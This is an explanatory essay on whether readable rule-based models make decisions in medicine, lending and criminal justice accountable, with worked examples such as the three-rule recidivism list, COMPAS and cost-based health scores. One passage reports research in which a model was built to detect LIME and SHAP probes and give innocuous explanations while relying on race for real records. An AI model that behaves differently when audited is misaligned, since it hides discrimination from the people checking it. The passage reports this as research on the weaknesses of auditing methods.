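# Inspectable rules and accountability in medicine, credit and criminal justice

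## What inspectable rules are, and the argument that they support accountability

Hospitals, lenders and criminal courts use statistical models to make predictions from facts about a person, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan or whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Some of these models are inspectable, meaning that their complete decision procedure is available in a form a person can read. Inspectable models are usually built from symbolic rules, which are explicit if-then statements about named conditions such as "has asthma" or "late on a payment". Computer scientists call these conditions predicates. Since the 1970s researchers have argued that such rules help to make high-stakes decisions accountable, because experts can read, check and change them. This argument makes separate claims about readers, models and institutions, and some could be true even if others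 are false.

Much of the literature uses the broader word "interpretable" instead. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) apply it to any model constrained to be easier for people to understand, including some neural networks.

### Rule lists, rule sets, trees and point scores

A much-discussed example has only three rules. Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, printed it as a model of recidivism, meaning in this case a new arrest within two years of release. Slightly reworded, it runs:

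1. If the person is male and 18 to 20 years old, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.

If none of the three applies, the prediction is no arrest.

Suppose Marcus is 22 and has two prior offences, and Elena is 35 and has three. Marcus is too old for the first rule, but the second fits him, so the prediction is an arrest and the third rule isn't checked. No rule fits Elena, so the prediction is no arrest. A reader can also see what would change these predictions. Marcus's would change to no arrest on his 24th birthday if his record stayed the same, and Elena's would change to an arrest if she had one more offence.

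A model of this form is a rule list, a set of rules tried in a fixed order. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) defines rule lists formally. Each rule has the form pₖ → qₖ, where pₖ is a condition that is true or false of a person and qₖ is a prediction. The list ends with a default rule, whose condition is always true. A person receives the prediction of the first rule whose condition is true of them, so a rule "captures" only people who met none of the earlier conditions.

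The three rules look like a court clerk's rule of thumb, but an algorithm found them. CORELS, the program that Angelino and colleagues built, searched records from Broward County, Florida, for the list with the lowest value of

share of past cases predicted wrongly + λ × number of rules.

λ is the penalty for each rule in the list. At λ = 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included, which is why the list is so short. Angelino and colleagues caution that the list is only predictive and unfit for making policy, because it doesn't identify causes or account for the harm each type of mistake does.

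A rule set has no order, so several rules may apply to the same case. In the usual version, the answer is yes if at least one rule fits. The recidivism list happens to work this way too, because all three of its rules predict an arrest and reordering them changes no predictions. But if the list also had a rule predicting no arrest for anyone over 60, a 65-year-old with five prior offences would get "no arrest" if that rule came first and "arrest" if it came last. *Truly Unordered Probabilistic Rule Sets for Multi-class Classification* (2022) gives this as a reason to prefer sets, since a reader of a list has to understand how the rules relate as well as what each one contains. The paper also finds that most methods advertised as producing unordered rules implicitly rank them, so the predictions of a supposed rule set can still depend on order.

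Decision trees arrange the same material as branching questions, where each answer leads to another question or to a prediction. Rudin and colleagues explain that a rule list is a tree that branches on one side only, and that anyone can turn a tree into a rule list by writing out each path as a rule. The resulting list makes the same predictions but may be longer.

A point score assigns a fixed, whole number of points to each listed fact about a person, adds up the points that apply, and compares the total with a threshold. The table shows one that Rudin and colleagues reprint, a screen for obstructive sleep apnoea (a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep). The patient in the table is invented, a 62-year-old woman with high blood pressure and a body mass index of 31.

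| Fact about the patient | Points available | This patient |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 60 or over | 4 | 4 |
| High blood pressure | 4 | 4 |
| Body mass index of 30 or more | 2 | 2 |
| Body mass index of 40 or more | 2 more | 0 |
| Female | −6 | −6 |
| Total | | 4 |

A total above 1 is a positive screen, so she should go for a diagnostic test. Without the high blood pressure, her total would be 0 and the screen would be negative. Sums like these are easy to redo in one's head, which is much of the appeal. But because the points are simply added, a score of this form cannot make one fact count only when another is present, as the rule about men aged 18 to 20 does, unless its designer lists the combination as a separate fact.

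### Black boxes and explanations after the fact

Rudin compared the three-rule list with COMPAS, a risk tool that courts in many parts of the United States use in bail, parole and sentencing decisions. By her count, COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and the company that owns it keeps the formula secret.

COMPAS is a black box, a model that people cannot follow. Rudin distinguishes models that are too complicated for anyone to understand from models whose owners refuse to disclose them. Publishing every number inside a large neural network would not make it understandable, although outsiders could see what goes in and run test cases. COMPAS seems to be secret rather than too complicated. Its documentation suggests a fairly simple formula, so publication might be enough to make it inspectable, but while the formula stays secret, researchers may not even be able to query it. Rudin also points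 out that a company that wants to protect its product has a reason to complicate it, because outsiders could reconstruct a very short secret formula from its outputs.

Many developers keep the black box and add a post-hoc explanation, an account of the model's output that a second method produces afterward, such as a small, readable model trained to imitate the large one. An explanation's fidelity is the share of cases in which it gives the same output as the model. Fidelity is easily confused with faithfulness, which means describing what the model actually computes. An imitation can match nearly all of the model's outputs but compute them differently. Rudin mainly objects that post-hoc explanations are often unfaithful.

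### Accountability needs someone to answer to

In everyday political talk, "accountable" can mean little more than "well run". Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, proposed a narrower definition in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, which may be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a professional body. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These need not be formal. An ombudsman, for example, often has no power to punish but still gets people redress. If no consequence is possible, though, the actor is only providing information. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) cites a survey by Maranke Wieringa which found that work on algorithms typically follows Bovens's definition.

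A point score can't be questioned or penalised, so the actors in Bovens's sense are the people and organisations that built the model, bought it or relied on it. They may answer to different forums or to none. For example, a judge who follows a risk score answers to an appeal court, but the company that sold the score may not. Bovens's account is also retrospective. When doctors review a set of rules before a hospital adopts it, they are carrying out expert validation, in which people who know the field check whether the rules are sound. This may well improve the rules, but Bovens would class it as participation rather than accountability, because no one has yet had to answer for a decision.

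On this account, accountability requires more than transparency, because publishing something does not guarantee that any particular body will scrutinise it. Canada's immigration department, for example, uses an algorithm to sort visitor-visa applications from abroad by risk. The government has published a peer review of the system by the National Research Council and an impact assessment, a questionnaire whose weighted answers place the system on one of four impact levels. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines these documents alongside Reddit discussions among applicants. The documents emphasise transparency and procedural safeguards, but the applicants had no access to the logic of the decisions and were comparing cases to try to work it out. People who post on Reddit are hardly a random sample of applicants, but however many applicants were confused, publishing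 the documents informed the public without obliging any official to answer an applicant's question or face consequences for a bad decision.

Publishing the triage rules themselves would have spared applicants a good deal of guesswork, so one could argue that Canada disclosed the wrong thing. Applicants would still have needed contestability, the practical ability to challenge a decision and have it corrected, which must come from a court, a tribunal or an official with the power to reopen the file.

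### Where the argument came from

Readable scores were used in criminal justice before computers were. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a parole score for Illinois. Rudin recounts that it counted being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant" towards a prediction of failure. Anyone who reads the score today can see what is wrong with it, but being able to read it evidently did not stop people from adopting it.

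The idea that a program should show its rules took hold in the 1970s with expert systems, programs that reasoned from rules taken from human specialists. A famous example is MYCIN, which advised doctors on infections. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues observed that such a system could explain itself by printing the rules it had used, but only if those rules adequately showed why it acted. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by people who worked on these systems, credits a 1973 essay by a researcher named Gorry with the case for having programs explain themselves. Gorry argued that if doctors were to improve a program directly, they had to see each step and fact it had used so they could correct any that were wrong. The same history adds a reason closer to accountability: doctors bear moral and legal responsibility for acting on a program's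 advice, so they need to understand the basis for it.

Since the 1970s, United States law has required lenders to give refused applicants the reasons. A credit scorecard, which scores borrowers with points, supplies these with little extra work, because they are the items on which the applicant lost the most points. Rule sets can also supply reasons. In one of Rudin's examples, a lender refuses anyone with at least four bad past accounts, and also anyone with both a recent missed payment and a high proportion of delinquent accounts. The full model might contain hundreds of such rules, but a refused applicant needs to see only one that applies, because that rule is enough for refusal whatever else is in the file.

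By 2019 the alternative to inspectable rules was a black box with an explanation attached, and Rudin's paper called for replacing it. She rejected the belief that accuracy generally requires complexity, at least for data made up of meaningful facts such as age or past convictions. She also pointed out that COMPAS ignores how serious the current charge is, so judges have to consider that themselves, and she suspected that many did not know this. Typing errors were another concern. If a clerk gets 1% of entries wrong, a form with 130 entries has about a 73% chance of containing at least one mistake, compared with about 3% for the three facts in the short list. She suggested a rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how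 well interpretable methods do on the same task.

People still make this argument, and language models have renewed interest in it by making rules easier to write. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Heuristic Learning*, have a language model draft a medical prediction program and then revise it in small edits, keeping the valid versions so that people can audit the logic. *RuleChef* (2026) applies a similar approach to text processing. It argues that the main problem with rules was always the labour of writing and maintaining them, and that in medicine, law or finance nobody can certify a prediction without tracing it to an explicit pattern. *Optimal Pattern Detection Tree for Symbolic Rule-Based Classification* (2026) predicts that doctors and nurses will review rules and give feedback, and that this will lead to more reliable decisions.

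### The argument in six premises

Few of these works set out every step. Written in full, the argument needs six premises:

1. People can read the rules.
2. What they read is what the model computes.
3. Experts who read the rules find the errors in them.
4. Experts can repair the rules and foresee the effect.
5. Affected people and institutions can use what the rules show to hold someone to account.
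6. The cost in accuracy is acceptable.

The claim that people can read the rules is a claim about readers. It seems obvious when there are three rules, but less so as lists grow or as more depends on the word "otherwise". *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) goes further, objecting that the ideal of transparency confuses seeing with knowing and that large amounts of information about a system can make people worse at spotting its mistakes.

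Rules have their clearest advantage over post-hoc explanations in how well the text matches the computation. If the court really runs the printed list of rules, the two match by construction.

People can read a rule list without finding its errors. For a woman with three prior offences, the recidivism list predicts no arrest if she is 20, an arrest if she is 21, and no arrest again once she turns 24. A reader can go through the three rules several times and miss this. A criminologist who notices it has good reason to ask the developers about it, because the list doesn't show whether the pattern is real or an accident of the Florida data.

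A set of rules this small looks easy to repair. Suppose a court strikes out the rule about young men. Predictions would change only for men aged 18 to 20 with three or fewer prior offences, who would move from "arrest" to "no arrest". Men of that age with longer records would still be predicted "arrest" under the last rule. A reader can work this out from the rules alone, but needs data to tell whether the predictions get better or worse.

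Marcus's case shows how a person could use the rules to hold someone to account. He learns that his age and his two prior offences produced the prediction. If one of those offences belongs to another man with the same name, he can show that the prediction should have been "no arrest". He is in a far stronger position than if he had been told only that a secret score was high. But this helps him little unless somebody has to listen, so the fifth premise is as much about courts and regulators as about models.

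Unlike the other premises, the accuracy premise contains a value judgement about how many extra mistakes would be acceptable and who should bear them. An experiment can only measure how many more mistakes, if any, a short list makes.

Not everyone who favors rules needs all six. A hospital that only wants a better model can rely on the first four and the last, and its patients may never learn that the rules exist. A defendant contesting a score may need only a readable rule, assurance that it is the one actually used, and a forum in which to challenge the score, even if no expert has found a flaw in the model. It is a mistake to treat evidence for one of these uses as evidence for the other. Rudin and colleagues say that interpretable models let people decide whether to trust them, so a model can succeed even when a doctor reads its score and refuses to use it.

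All six depend on the assumption, which advocates seldom state, that the rules expose everything that matters. A rule list shows how predicates lead to a prediction, but not how someone established that a predicate is true in a given case or whether the predicted outcome was the right one to predict. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) describes safety rules that clinicians wrote for mental-health chatbots, with formal proofs that the software applies them consistently. The rules test 16 facts about a conversation, and a language model supplies 15 of them. The clinicians extended one rule to cover self-injury without suicidal intent. The new wording changed the outcome of 5 conversations out of 294 when the language model had extracted the facts under its earlier instructions, and the same wording changed 42 when it had extracted them under revised instructions.

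## Whether the explanation matches what the model computes

A court that uses the three-rule recidivism list can describe its model completely by printing the list, as long as the ages and prior offences come from records rather than being inferred by a neural network. Anyone who relies on a post-hoc explanation of a black box has to check how well the explanation matches what the model computes.

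Fidelity is the usual measure of agreement. If f is the black box and g is the explanation, then over a set of n test cases

fidelity = (number of cases in which g(x) = f(x)) ÷ n.

If a small decision tree gives the same answer as a black box for 900 of 1,000 defendants, its fidelity is 90%. But if 200 of the defendants are under 21, all 100 disagreements could be among them, and the tree would disagree with the black box on half of that group. Fidelity also compares only outputs. Suppose the black box counts prior offences and the tree counts missed court dates. The two might still agree on all 1,000 people, because the same people tend to have both, and the tree would have perfect fidelity without being faithful to how the black box reaches its answers.

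### Rudin's dilemma and the dispute over COMPAS

Rudin argues that if an explanation always agreed with the black-box model it describes, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and a reader can't tell which ones. She concludes that people cannot trust such an explanation, and therefore cannot trust the model either.

The first half of the argument works well against explanations that imitate a whole model, but less well against an account of a single decision. "Anyone with five prior offences gets a prediction of arrest" could be exactly true of a black box without being able to replace it. The final step, from distrusting the explanation to distrusting the box, also seems too quick, since a box can pass tests of its accuracy even if its explanation is bad. But explanations that are right nine times in ten still fail the defendant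 who receives a wrong one.

Rudin's main example is the accusation by ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, that COMPAS was racially biased. On her reading, ProPublica fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores using race, age and criminal history. Race still made a difference after the model accounted for the other two, so ProPublica concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that imitates COMPAS could reproduce many of its scores by using race even if COMPAS never did.

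COMPAS also seems to be nonlinear, which weakens the inference. Suppose the true scores fall steeply between the ages of 18 and 25 and hardly at all afterwards. A straight line fitted to them will be too low for the youngest defendants. If one racial group has more very young defendants, adding race to the linear model can improve the fit even though the formula doesn't use race.

Rudin calls it "entirely possible" that COMPAS does not use race, but she doesn't show this, and outsiders can't check while the formula is secret. Even a score that ignores race can be higher on average for one racial group, so her objection doesn't settle whether the scores were fair. She proposes calling such imitations of a model "summaries of predictions" so that nobody mistakes a trend in the outputs for the way the model works.

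### How post-hoc methods can mislead

Two of the best-known post-hoc methods, LIME and SHAP, explain one prediction at a time. They make many altered copies of a person's record, run the black box on the copies, and fit a simple weighted sum to the results. The fitted sum g is the one that minimises

Σ [f(x′) − g(x′)]² π(x′) + Ω(g),

where the x′ are the altered copies, π(x′) gives some copies more weight than others, typically those closest to the original, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. This is a local version of fidelity. The user sees a list of facts about the person, each with a number for how much it pushed the prediction up or down.

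Many of the altered copies that LIME and SHAP feed to a model don't resemble any real person, so a model can be built to detect them and treat them differently. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier to tell real records from altered ones, then used it to build a model that relied on race alone for real records and on something harmless for the rest. Both methods gave innocuous explanations for this model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still cites this result, and concludes that an explanation offered as evidence of fairness is evidence only that someone generated an explanation. That conclusion is fair where a vendor controls the model and has a motive to deceive, but a developer looking for bugs in her own model has no such motive.

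Explanations produced in good faith can also conflict. LIME sets its weights by rules of thumb and SHAP derives them from game theory, so the two may rank the same facts differently for the same person. Krishna and colleagues documented such disagreements in a 2022 paper. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) list that paper among ten works that argue against using post-hoc explanations in high-stakes settings, in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*.

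A more recent objection concerns what people could prove with an explanation even if it were accurate. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) consider a loan applicant who was refused but believes she would have repaid. She needs grounds for overturning the refusal by the lender's own standard, which is to lend whenever the probability of repayment is above some threshold. They ask whether popular explanation methods, combined with sound common sense about lending, can supply those grounds.

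A counterfactual explanation describes a similar applicant who would have received a different decision. Suppose a rejected applicant earns £30,000 and learns she would have been approved at £30,100. She reasonably thinks £100 shouldn't matter. If she's right, one of the two decisions is wrong, but it might be the approval at £30,100 rather than her rejection.

LIME is even less useful to her. It might show that asking for a larger loan would have raised the model's estimate of her chance of repayment, which seems backwards. Suppose the lender requires an 80% chance of repayment, and the model estimates hers at 60% for the smaller loan and 62% for the larger one, when the true figures are 61% and 58%. The model is wrong about the effect of loan size, but refusing both loans is still correct.

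Freiesleben and colleagues prove a similar limit for Anchors, a method that produces a local rule under which the model's answer almost always stays the same. In each case, an explanation that conflicts with common sense shows that the model makes an error on some input close to the applicant's, but most models make errors somewhere.

A printed rule list has much the same limit. A reader can be certain, as they couldn't be with LIME, that the recidivism list treats a woman with three prior offences differently at 20 and at 21. But the list doesn't show which of the two predictions is wrong.

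Freiesleben and colleagues identify other evidence that can justify reversing a decision, including disagreement among equally good models. Suppose a lender trains 100 models in the same way, and 60 of them would refuse an applicant whom the other 40 would approve. Whichever decision is correct, at least 40 models are wrong about her, so a model picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong. A rule list may also have equally good alternatives, and reading it won't reveal them.

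The applicant could also bring evidence that the model never considered, or show that the lender had her facts wrong and that the correct facts would have changed the outcome. Readable rules help most with showing that an error changed the outcome. Marcus, the 22-year-old with another man's offence on his record, can work out the corrected prediction from the printed list of rules. If the model is a black box, the applicant needs the lender to let her run it again with different inputs.

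### What defenders of post-hoc explanations reply

Many refused applicants want to know what to change before they apply again, not to overturn the decision, and a counterfactual answers that question directly. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) adds that counterfactuals take little computation, work with any model and don't require the organisation to reveal the model's inner workings. They are also easier to understand. However, the paper is pessimistic about using them as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked.

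A counterfactual can mislead even when it is used as advice. In an example from Günther and colleagues, a bank turns down a 32-year-old applicant who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account, and tells her to raise the balance to $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year, so she will be 34 when she reapplies, and she may have saved more than the bank asked. She assumes that neither her age nor the extra savings will count against her, but with a complicated model either could.

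To fix this, Günther and colleagues propose that the provider issue each explanation with a card stating the limits within which it holds. The advice on one sample card, for a German credit dataset, is to open a savings account and build it up to 100 marks. The advice stays valid above that amount as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, but changes in other facts, such as the applicant's job, may alter the result. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual carries information about how the model behaves, in a technical sense they define, if and only if it has a region of stability around either the suggested change or the applicant's own facts. That region might be too small to be useful, but the card would show this.

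Their results for SHAP nearly restore Rudin's dilemma. SHAP splits a prediction into one contribution per fact, and the contributions add up to the difference from the average prediction. A doctor might see that age contributes more for older patients and infer that a given patient's predicted risk would rise with age. But in one plotted example, the prediction falls as the patient's age increases and everything else stays fixed, because changing the age also changes the contributions of other facts. This cannot happen when the model is additive, meaning a sum of separate terms, one for each fact. SHAP describes additive models exactly, but people can understand these models, such as a simple point score, without it. Günther and colleagues can answer that many complicated models are roughly additive among similar patients, and that their card shows the doctor whether this is true.

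*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) implies that the repair is inadequate. It argues that any attempt to approximate a complex function with a simple one is inherently unstable, and that a person who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation of the model. The second point is right about LIME. But the paper goes too far in saying that post-hoc explanations have no formal relationship to the model's reasoning, because a guarantee of stability is a proven statement about the model itself. The guarantee's value depends on whether the provider computed it honestly, so the cards move responsibility to the provider, but someone still has to check the provider's work.

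### Whether a rule explains its own prediction

It is natural to assume that the rule that applied to a person is the reason for the prediction. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, show that this can fail even for short rule lists. They define a reason in terms of sufficiency. Let κ be the model, v a person's facts and c the prediction. A set X of those facts is sufficient if

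for every possible person x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for every fact i in X, then κ(x) = c.

Everyone who shares those facts gets the same prediction, whatever else is true of them. If every fact in X is needed to make it sufficient, X is an abductive explanation, also called a minimal sufficient reason.

The first rule of the recidivism list applies to a 19-year-old man with five prior offences, so the list appears to predict an arrest because he is young and male. His age and sex are a minimal sufficient reason for the prediction, but so are his five prior offences alone, because the last rule would predict an arrest at any age. If he proved that the court had his date of birth wrong, the prediction would be the same. He can't learn this from the rule that applied, but he can by reading the rest of the list.

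These explanations are exact, so Rudin's claim that explanations "must be wrong" doesn't apply to them. A statement about why one person received a prediction can be true without reproducing the rest of the model.

In the recidivism list, the conditions of whichever rule applies are always sufficient, because all three rules predict an arrest. Lists with mixed predictions are harder. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev give this example, here with letters for the facts:

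1. If A and C, predict 1.
2. Otherwise, if B, D and F, predict 0.
3. Otherwise, if C but not A, predict 1.
4. Otherwise, if D and F, predict 0.
5. Otherwise, if neither A nor C, predict 1.
6. Otherwise, if F, predict 0.
7. Otherwise, predict 1.

Suppose B, D and F are true and the other facts are false. The second rule applies and the prediction is 0. But B, D and F are not sufficient for that prediction, because if A and C were also true, the first rule would give 1. B, D and F are sufficient if C is false, but then B is unnecessary, because the fourth rule would still give 0 without it. So D and F without C is a minimal sufficient reason. Another is B, D and F without A, because the first rule then can't apply and the second always does. Both reasons include the absence of a fact that isn't in the second rule.

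A patient reader can work this out for a seven-line list, but the problem becomes computationally hard as lists grow. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev prove that deciding whether any change in the facts would alter a rule list's prediction is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every large case. Finding one minimal sufficient reason in a rule list is also computationally hard. These results concern the worst case as lists get longer, so they are no reason to worry about a list of three rules. In practice, existing software finds such reasons efficiently, which Marques-Silva and Ignatiev count as an argument for using rule models. This differs from the usual argument for rule models because it relies on a program to explain the rules.

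Decision trees are easier for software to handle, but they can still mislead readers. In a tree for noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), one path tests five facts when two are enough to determine the prediction. In some trees, a path tests every fact in the data when one would be enough.

### Contradictions and padding in learned rule sets

Two rules in a rule set may also make opposite predictions about the same case, a problem that Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) call negative overlap in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*. Their example has four rules and some background facts, including that people have a salary if and only if they are at least 18. The last column of the table applies the rules to an adult who is coded blue and has a salary, a size of 130 and a weight of 82.

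| Rule | Conditions | Output | Applies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Has a salary; size is not 140; older than 10; coded blue; weight over 80 | 1 | Yes |
| R2 | Has a salary; size is 140 | 1 | No |
| R3 | Has a salary; weight over 90 | 1 | No |
| R4 | Size over 120; weight under 85 | 0 | Yes |

R1 gives 1 and R4 gives 0, but the software will still produce an answer because it has some way of breaking ties, such as a hidden ranking of the rules. That tie-breaker is part of the model, so a printed copy of the four rules leaves out part of the decision procedure.

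R1 also contains two redundant conditions. "Older than 10" adds nothing, because anyone with a salary is at least 18. Without "size is not 140", R1 would also cover some salaried people of size 140, but R2 already gives all of them the same output. A reader who took either condition as part of the reason for the output would be mistaken.

Siala and colleagues also describe R3 as redundant, but this doesn't follow from the rules as printed. A salaried person coded red, with size 130 and weight 95, meets R3 and no other rule. If specialists can make a mistake with four rules in a paper about checking rules, we shouldn't expect a busy official to do better with a hundred.

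When a rule tests for exact values and never conflicts with another, its conditions are sufficient for its prediction. If no rules in the set conflict and the rule has no redundant conditions, its conditions are also minimal, and a person can read the reason for the prediction directly from the rule. Siala and colleagues tested whether common software learns rules like this. They ran Orange, a widely used toolkit, on public datasets and obtained 127 rule sets, averaging about 175 rules each. Among pairs of rules with different predictions, about half could apply to the same case. For Boomer, another program, the figure was 99%. This is expected because Boomer deliberately combines overlapping rules to gain accuracy, but a user who chose it for its readable rules might not know that.

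In these percentages, two rules overlap if some combination of facts satisfies both, even if no one in the data has that combination. The tests ruled out only basic impossibilities, such as a length that is both 17 and over 30. Some overlaps may require combinations as unlikely as a child with a salary, so the share of real people who receive contradictory answers could be much smaller.

Trees avoid overlap because each case follows a single path, but they contain more redundant conditions like "size is not 140". Siala and colleagues trained 196 classification trees with scikit-learn, a standard machine-learning library. Their analysis ran out of time on 21 trees. The other 175 all had at least one redundant condition, and on average a third of their conditions were redundant. For trees built by software that searches for optimal trees, the average was 10% among those with any redundant conditions.

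Post-hoc explanations can also conflict with one another. Siala and colleagues generated Anchors for four kinds of model on data about recidivism, loans and income, and looked for pairs of local rules that conflicted. They found conflicts for every model, in 0.25% to 9.4% of pairs, a far lower share than for the rule-learning programs. But Anchors have no tie-breaker, so when two of them conflict, at least one is wrong about what the black box would do.

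This evidence supports a narrower version of the claim that people read what the model computes. A published rule model is faithful if the publication includes the order of the rules or the method of breaking ties. Whether a reader can find the reason for one person's prediction depends on how short and tidy the rules are, and common software doesn't reliably produce tidy ones.

### Faithful explanations and legal ones

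An exact account of a computation can still fail as a legal justification. If a welfare office's software applied last year's income limit, a refused applicant could receive a perfect record of every rule it used, and the refusal would still be unlawful. *An Uninterpretable Right* argues that legal explanations presuppose a normative justification, a reason why the decision was right, and that most machine-learning systems can't meaningfully provide one. Learned rules don't provide one either. The rule about men aged 18 to 20 describes a pattern in Florida's records, and a court would need another reason to hold a man's youth against him.

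The law also calls for explanations in different settings. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024) distinguishes the need to explain the whole model from the need to explain one decision. A printed rule list meets the first need better than the second.

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, built a system that checks an agency's stated reasons against the law without examining how the agency's software works. They applied it to CalFresh, California's food-assistance programme. A language model translates the regulations into formal rules, each with its legal citation, and translates the county's reasons into the same vocabulary. A solver, a program that tests logical consistency, checks whether the reasons, the facts and the outcome can all hold under the regulations. If they can't, it lists a small group of provisions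 involved in the conflict.

In one case, San Diego County stopped a man's benefits because his income was too high for a household of one. His monthly wages of $728.11 and unemployment benefit of $1,950.30 came to $2,678.41, above the limit of $2,082. The explanation passed the check, but the check took the total as given, and the man's objection was about what belonged in it. At his hearing, he did not dispute the amounts but testified that someone had told him his unemployment benefit wouldn't count as income. A different regulation does count it, and he lost.

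Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla tested the system on 50 appeal decisions. They ran each one unchanged and again with the outcome reversed, so that, for example, an approval came with an explanation that the applicant's income was too high. The system classified about 98% of the explanations correctly. It was worse at identifying the relevant provision, with scores between 0.51 for income cases and 0.83 for citizenship cases, where 1 is perfect. A real notice is more likely to contain a subtler error than a reversed outcome, such as an overlooked exception or an old limit, and the experiment doesn't measure how often the system would catch those.

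If the check fails, the stated reasons don't support the decision, though other reasons might. Passing doesn't guarantee that the explanation is faithful, since a county could give a lawful reason that played no part in its software's decision. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla stress that none of this depends on machine learning. Benefit systems such as CalFresh already use rule-based decision trees, or automated screening combined with caseworkers' discretion, and applicants struggle to reconstruct the decisions because the regulations are layered and change often.

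## What a readable rule leaves out: targets, data and learned conditions

The three-rule recidivism list predicts a new arrest, and a court could apply it exactly as printed without understanding that. A judge deciding whether to release someone presumably cares about new crimes, and arrests are a good guide to crimes only if police catch different groups of offenders at about the same rate.

### Arrests and crimes, spending and need

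Suppose 300 of every 1,000 people use illegal drugs in each of two neighbourhoods. Police patrol Northside more heavily, so they arrest a third of the users there but only a tenth of those in Southside. That produces 100 arrests per 1,000 people in Northside and 30 in Southside. A rule that predicts more arrests in Northside is accurate, but it would be a mistake to conclude that more people use drugs there. Testing the rule on next year's records won't expose this mistake, because those records come from the same patrols. The recidivism list has this problem in both the outcome it predicts and its count of prior offences, since both depend on whom the police caught.

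Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To Predict and Serve?*, found this pattern in Oakland, California. They estimated drug use from a national health survey and compared it with police records. Estimated use was spread fairly evenly across the city, while drug arrests were concentrated in a few neighbourhoods. They then ran a published policing algorithm on the arrest records. It would have directed police to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in the two groups. The gap between recorded and actual crime is probably much smaller for homicide, which police usually hear about regardless of who commits it.

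Arrest is a proxy here, a recorded outcome that stands in for the one people care about. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) documented the best-known medical example of a proxy. American hospitals and insurers used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programmes offering extra nursing and appointments. The programmes were meant for people with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost in the following year.

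Obermeyer and colleagues compared the algorithm's scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The algorithm predicted costs about equally accurately for both groups, but Black patients cost roughly $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had less access to care. When a simulation replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients, the Black share of that group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

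The algorithm did not use race, so checking the formula for race would not have revealed the problem, which was the choice of target. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the same patient data, Black patients made up 14.1% of the top-scoring group if the target was cost and 26.7% if it was the number of active chronic conditions. A careful reader who knew that the score predicted cost could have guessed at the problem, but measuring it required health records.

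The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score by 84%. In October 2019, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to the manufacturer's parent company telling it to stop using the algorithm unless it could show that the algorithm didn't discriminate. In 2024 the federal health department issued a rule requiring health-care providers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age or similar characteristics as inputs. A hospital following that rule might have flagged the cost algorithm because it used age and sex, but neither input caused the bias.

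### Rules that can be read but not justified

Even when a rule has the right target, readers may be unable to tell whether it is a good rule. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) separates two complaints that people often confuse. A model is inscrutable if people can't follow how it reaches its outputs, and printing its rules solves that problem. The model may still be nonintuitive, meaning that people can follow the rules but can't see why the facts it uses should lead to those outputs.

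In *What Does Your Credit-Card Company Know About You?*, the journalist Charles Duhigg (2009) described an analysis of card purchases at the retailer Canadian Tire, which found that customers who bought felt pads to stop chair legs scratching the floor rarely missed payments. If a lender made this a scorecard item worth 15 points, an applicant who missed the cutoff by 10 points could see that buying felt pads would have got her the loan. She could check the sum but would still have no idea whether refusing her was reasonable.

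People can easily make up a justification for a rule. Felt pads may be a sign that someone is careful with money as well as floors, but they could also be a sign of owning a home with wooden floors, in which case the lender is penalising renters. Selbst and Barocas worry about how readily people supply such stories, because people may not question a rule further if it sounds sensible. Intuition can also lead people to reject valid rules. Machine learning is valuable partly because it finds real patterns nobody would have guessed, and a lender or hospital that discarded every surprising rule would lose them. Doctors had good reason to distrust a learned rule that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk, but they couldn't tell what was wrong with it from their surprise alone.

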